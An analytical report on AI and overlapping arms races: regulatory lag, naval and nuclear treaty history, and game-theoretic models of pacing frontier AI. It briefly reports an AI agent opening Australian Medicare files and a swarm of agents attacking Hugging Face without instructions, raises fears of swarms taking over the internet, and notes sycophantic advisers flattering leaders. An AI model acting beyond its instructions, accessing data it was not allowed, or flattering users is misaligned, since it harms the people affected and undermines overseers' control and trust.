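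The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The declaration they issued with Vladimir Putin the same day does not mention AI. In the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents repeat that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

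Bessent's account does not define "involved". An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may have no real chance to reject it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the same expert dialogue as Sisson, wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. A useful definition might require a minimum time for the decision and some evidence from outside the AI system.

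The warnings have continued since the Shenzhen meeting. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reported on 2 December that speakers at a forum on the treaty banning nuclear weapons feared AI in defence systems would leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis.

### How far laws lag behind

Lawmakers have more time to act than a commander under attack, but they also need much more. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring audits of AI developers starting in 2028, about eighteen months later. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double 4.5 times in that period, and by the first audit models could complete tasks about 23 times as long as when the governor signed the law.

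The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The first duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Governments can also lose time because they do not know what has happened. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, twelve weeks later.

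| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizons, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: from signing the law to the first audits | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| European Union: postponement of the first high-risk duties | 16 months | 16 times | 5 times |
| Australia: from the agent's access to the government's learning of it | 12 weeks | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

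These multiples do not measure how much more dangerous AI will become, and the trend could slow. They also do not mean the laws will be out of date. A rule about one particular technique might become outdated, but an auditor can still check in 2028 whether a company follows its own safety procedures, whatever model exists by then.

Some of the delay may be useful, because companies can change their behaviour before a law applies and auditors need time to train. Audits that began immediately with unqualified staff might be worthless. The comparison measures only how far AI may advance before anyone has to prove compliance.

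The Australian delay is the shortest in the table but in one way the most serious, because a government cannot respond to an incident it has not heard of. The dates do not show how much of the twelve weeks passed before OpenAI noticed the incident. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would be a simple way to shorten any delay after that, and lawmakers could set one without predicting what AI will be able to do. Early reports would sometimes be wrong, but companies could correct them.

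Voluntary agreements can start much sooner than laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But a company that ignores the accord risks only its reputation, and it has most reason to do so when a competitor is close behind.

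Congress has moved more slowly on military AI. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, and Frudd reported in late November that neither had passed. Most bills never pass, so this is weak evidence that AI in particular is developing too fast for Congress to keep up.

Weapons programmes commit governments for much longer. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Ten years later, the technology would have made about a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines. The example is hypothetical, and trials at sea could slow such progress considerably, but it shows that a government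 may have to choose a weapon long before it can know whether the weapon will still work.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Leaders could save time by agreeing in advance what they will do if AI reaches a certain level. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest defining a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. They worry that if each advance is modest, no single one will persuade everybody that something serious is happening. With a trigger in place, leaders would not have to start that argument when AI is already accelerating rapidly.

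A trigger works only if someone can measure it in time. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose sharply within six months, so a regulator that measured it once a year could learn far too late that it had passed the limit. Companies would also have reason to choose measures that kept them below the limit. Even a threshold a company wrote for itself can be hard to interpret, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold show.

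Lawmakers could also choose the wrong trigger. They might halt useful work because of a harmless advance, or overlook a weaker model that is more useful to criminals. A safer trigger would automatically start less disruptive measures, such as an outside test and a report to the government, and let leaders decide whether to impose a ban or a pause. This would be somewhat slower, but leaders would have recent evidence when they decide.

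### Agencies with standing powers

An agency that already has legal authority can act without waiting for a new law. On 16 November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

Governments can reverse such decisions just as quickly. Earlier in 2026 the same department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Cipher Brief. A company that expects the rules to change again has less reason to invest in complying with them.

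Standing powers are also open to abuse. After Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had historically reserved this authority for foreign adversaries and had never used it against an American company. Anthropic sued. A government can use the same power to respond quickly to a dangerous AI company or to punish one for insisting on limits. Court review and expiry dates can reduce this risk, but letting courts suspend orders also slows the government's response somewhat.

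Besides legal authority, agencies need staff who understand the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that government hiring procedures often reject skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. Higher pay for experts might help, but governments would still be competing with AI companies for them.

### AI advice for officials

AI could help officials keep up by checking claims, making forecasts and comparing policies. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. Governments could remove that obstacle by approving secure versions and training staff before an emergency.

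Amdahl's law also limits how much AI advice can speed up political decisions. Officials would still have to check the advice, and negotiating a treaty can take years however well each side is advised. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would remain bottlenecks even with superintelligent advisers.

The advice could also be bad in ways that leaders like. A sycophantic model tends to confirm what its user believes, and politicians already choose human advisers partly for loyalty. Developers can train models to disagree, but a leader who dislikes being contradicted may pick a different model.

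Officials may also trust a good AI adviser too much. Scharre gives the example of drivers who relied on early versions of Tesla's Autopilot and had fatal accidents. If a model estimated a 70 percent chance of an attack, the reasons it gave a president might not reflect how it reached the figure. Nobody could test the figure's accuracy either, because there have been too few surprise attacks to compare it with.

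Officials can rely on AI most safely when they can check its answer, for example when it finds a contradiction in a long bill. They should rely on it least when judging whether a rival is about to attack. But in a crisis they have the least time to check its recommendations and are most tempted to accept them.

Better information does not help leaders who do not believe it. One of the national security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed said the problem was not a lack of information but "a visceral belief gap". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues report a feeling among the experts that leaders need direct experience with the technology. OpenAI would profit if leaders got that experience from its products, but the experts' complaint is plausible,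 since people who last tried AI a few years ago may badly underestimate it.

### Several domains at once

A government can hire more analysts, but it has only one president or prime minister. Competition in several domains can therefore delay decisions even if leaders could keep up with each race on its own.

A simple model of a queue shows how quickly the delay can grow. Suppose a head of government can settle an average of ten major questions a month, and each domain produces 1.5. If the questions arrive at random and the leader takes them in order, the standard formula for the average time from arrival to decision, in months, is:

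1 ÷ (10 − number of questions arriving each month)

With four domains the average is about 8 days, and with five it is 12. A sixth domain raises it to a month, because the leader has almost no spare capacity for the weeks when several questions arrive together. If AI then produced three questions a month instead of 1.5, questions would arrive faster than the leader could settle them, and the backlog would keep growing.

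Leaders deal with the most urgent questions first, so an AI bill may wait much longer than the average decision while they handle a missile crisis. Frequent crises also leave them less time for the laws and agreements that might prevent the next crisis.

Delegating to ministers eases the shortage of leaders' time, but it works less well when developments in one domain affect another. The official responsible for AI may see better image analysis as a useful commercial product, while the official responsible for nuclear forces may not hear of it until a rival is using it to look for missile launchers. Someone has to consider both domains, and that person's time is also scarce.

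Direct evidence for this shortage is thin. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that the leaders' meetings on 19 November covered nuclear weapons, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, oil shipments and American farm exports. Trump and Xi also discussed AI that day, but it did not appear in the three-way declaration. This fits the idea that other subjects crowd AI out, but the three governments may have omitted it because they disagreed, or because Washington and Beijing preferred to handle it between themselves. Better evidence would be records showing that decisions on AI were delayed whenever another crisis took up a leader's time.

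## Whether one race can be slowed while the others go on

If political leaders cannot decide faster, they can try to slow the arms races instead. Overlapping races make this harder, because a limit in one domain can push effort into another. A government that agrees to stop building one weapon keeps its engineers and its budget, and it still fears its rival.

### When a limit moves a race

The model of two states and two domains gives a rough idea of when this happens. Suppose a treaty holds both states' arms in domain 1 at a level K. With the same numbers as before (a = 0.8, c = 1 and g = 1), each state's arms in domain 2 settle at:

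5 × (1 + (b − d)K)

Here b measures how strongly a reaction in one domain carries over to the other, and d measures how strongly the two compete for money and engineers. If b is larger than d, a limit in one domain also lowers the level in the other. With b = 0.3 and d = 0.2, both domains settle at 10 without a treaty, but a cap of 4 in domain 1 lowers domain 2 to 7.

If d is larger, the treaty frees resources for the other domain. With b = 0.1 and d = 0.2, both domains settle at about 3.3 without a treaty. Capping domain 1 at 1 raises domain 2 to 4.5, so about half of the cut reappears there, though the total still falls from 6.7 to 5.5. However, the model counts all arms alike, and a treaty could do harm if states replaced one weapon with fewer, more dangerous ones.

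### Battleships and cruisers after 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan began another race in battleships. They ended it with the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, which France and Italy also signed. The five countries agreed to build almost no new battleships or battlecruisers for ten years. The treaty set long-term ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

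The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies soon treated the maximum size as the standard and competed in cruisers instead. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop this, partly because Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade while the United States preferred fewer, larger ones. The London Naval Treaty finally capped heavy cruisers in 1930, at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

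The new competition was much smaller than the one it replaced. The United States had given up six battleships and six battlecruisers of more than 43,000 tons each, about 520,000 tons in all. Its 18 heavy cruisers totaled about 180,000 tons, roughly a third as much, and it would probably have built some of them anyway.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both battleships and aircraft carriers, but it still moved some effort from battleships to carriers, which would later replace them as the main weapon at sea. Tonnage figures understate this effect. The United States turned two of its unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan also converted two large hulls.

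The ceilings lasted almost fifteen years. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and they expired at the end of 1936.

### Launchers and warheads after 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. One limited missile launchers for five years. It froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet, and capped missiles on submarines at 710 American and 950 Soviet. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site per side.

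Neither agreement limited the number of warheads on a missile. By the late 1970s the 1,046 American Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles carried roughly 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union kept 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles, as the freeze required. But the new missile it put in them could carry ten warheads, so those launchers alone allowed about 3,000.

The freeze did not cause this growth, which had begun two years earlier, but it left the two countries free to compete in the quantity that mattered more. The ABM Treaty worked better, since neither country built a nationwide defence while it lasted. The United States shut down its only site in 1976 and withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The agreements also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

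### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and a combined 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. It did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, missile defences or Russia's Poseidon torpedo.

| Agreement | What it capped | What it left free | When a later treaty closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Battleships, aircraft carriers | Number of cruisers | 1930, for heavy cruisers |
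| The 1972 agreements | Launchers, missile defences | Warheads per missile | 1991, when START I limited warheads |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Short-range weapons, missile defences, some new types | Not yet |

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the New START limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. When the treaty expired in February 2026, President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

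It is hard to check whether either country has done so. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries can add warheads to missiles they already have, and satellites cannot count those warheads. The United States can also reopen 56 submarine missile tubes that it disabled to meet the limits. The declaration that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents issued in November set no new limits.

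### Proposals to pace AI

Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to choose what to cap. If they limited the training of new models, companies and states could still build data centres, improve their algorithms or put existing models to military use.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. The request is modest, because a government could develop ways to verify a slowdown without committing to one.

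Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics is slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. In September he proposed slowing AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

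His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others could check their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where coordination raises legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

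Amodei does not want to stop training models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. He knows the models well, but this is a judgement, and he does not quantify the reduction.

In November he proposed legislation with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

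Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that a slowdown would do more good than harm. They would first define the level at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. If AI passed that level, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. This plan uses displacement by choosing in advance where the effort should go. It would still need a way to tell risky research from safe work inside a company.

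### Objections to a slowdown

President Trump rejected the idea within days, plainly expressing the front-runner's fear of being overtaken. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape in *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. If his doubts are justified, a modest slowdown in AI would weaken the United States less than Trump assumes, because American power also depends on those other strengths.

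Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can hold back a model it considers dangerous, but the argument for coordination is that it may not do so if it would lose customers. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also warned against restrictions on open models.

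Amodei's motives drew criticism too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and limits on competitors could help it. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* instead criticizes Anthropic for doing too little, calling even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

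The state-backed Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, but CoinGape traces it to the newspaper. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

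These controls would lengthen the American lead and make it safer for the United States to slow down. But they also make an agreement look to China like a way to stay behind. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci suggests stressing what both countries stand to lose, as negotiators did in the talks that led to the 1972 agreements. That would not settle the dispute over chips.

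### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have agreed on more than these reactions suggest, though not on how fast to develop AI. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two countries also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to meet again by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

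By December, the main public result was the understanding on human control of military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. The two sides describe it differently, and neither side's account of the meeting mentions a limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on chips for China.

A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. The two governments could also use it later to discuss suspected violations of an agreement. But it does not slow anything down, and its value depends on companies telling their own governments what has happened.

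### How hidden models tempt a company to cheat

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* examines whether two companies could pace themselves without a government. At every moment, each company chooses its speed, from a stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. When the more advanced company's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

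The result depends on how the yearly risk of disaster compares with two thresholds. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year, and pacing fails when the risk is lower than that. A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Slowing down is worthwhile against a rival that never slows only when the risk is higher than this second threshold. Between the two thresholds, both companies may pace or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other.

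Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, α is 40 percent, and β is 20 percent. The two levels are then 10 and 20 percent a year. If the risk is 8 percent a year, the companies race, although both know they will probably cause a disaster within ten years.

Companies also keep new models to themselves for a while before release. In the model, a company that breaks the agreement can race for the whole of this delay before its rival notices, and the rival can never recover the lost ground. Pacing therefore works only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, a constant yearly risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, and future profits that lose value at 30 percent a year, the formula gives these limits:

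| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 11 percent | 6 months |
| 12 percent | 13 months |
| 15 percent | 38 months |
| 20 percent or more | Any delay |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators. This supports the first step of Amodei's plan.

The model shows that pacing is possible but not guaranteed, since racing remains an equilibrium at every delay. It also assumes that companies know the risk exactly, which no real company does, and it covers only one domain. States could punish a cheat in other ways, such as cutting off its chips, which might make pacing easier. But a crisis over Taiwan could end their cooperation even if neither had cheated on AI.

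### How growing computing power wears out an agreement

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could keep a verified pause. In the paper's scenario, a country that starts six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

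During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Their computing power still doubles every six months because the agreement does not limit it, just as the number of warheads kept growing after 1972. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either country could advance by cheating. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap would not have changed.

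Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival fails to answer, and 1 for an open race. A country therefore gains 0.7 by getting away with cheating and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 percent. As the available time shrinks, the countries need more inspection to keep that chance high enough. After 18.9 months, inspection would cost more than they gain from cooperating.

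| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

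These figures don't predict how long a real treaty would last, because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs as illustrations. Deterrence in the example is also weak, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan treats the moment when the follower secretly overtakes the leader as decisive, although in his simulation the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced AI first.

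The dates also depend on the stakes. If the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent, as in the scenario he borrows, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting the race would be so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to do so. The more reliable conclusion is that inspections during a pause should get stricter over time, or the pause should also cover computing power.

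Rivalry in other domains could shorten the agreement further. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating, including 0.6 in money saved on AI development, which both might spend on missiles. If the added danger reduced that gain by 0.3 and nothing else changed, the response time required by Gan's formula would rise from 6.9 months to 13.6. The follower could catch up in 12 months, so the agreement would fail on the first day.

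### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a state would want a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

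If two equally capable states gain nothing from a safe loss, and small differences in capability have a large effect on who wins, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the result depends on trust.

A moratorium can fail even when a clear front-runner would prefer to pause whatever its rival does. Suppose C is 2 and the front-runner would win 88 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. The front-runner then prefers to pause, but the rival races because doing so raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

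When both states "pause" in the model, however, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. The result is therefore closer to a case for slow, perfectly safe development than for a ban, under which neither side would get the benefits of winning. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends with the first success, though a loser might build its own superintelligence later.

They argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, which would raise C. Their evidence is mostly polls, expert statements and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025, and Trump's response to Amodei is evidence against this. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

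Other weapons matter in the model only because they change the size of the winner's advantage. If a state's nuclear forces would still protect it after it lost the AI race, that advantage would be smaller. Reducing it by 30 percent lowers the first threshold from about 1.6 to 0.8, so states would have reason to pause even if the catastrophe they feared were much less severe. If AI instead helped the winner find its rival's submarines and missile launchers, the advantage would stay large and a pause would be harder to agree on.
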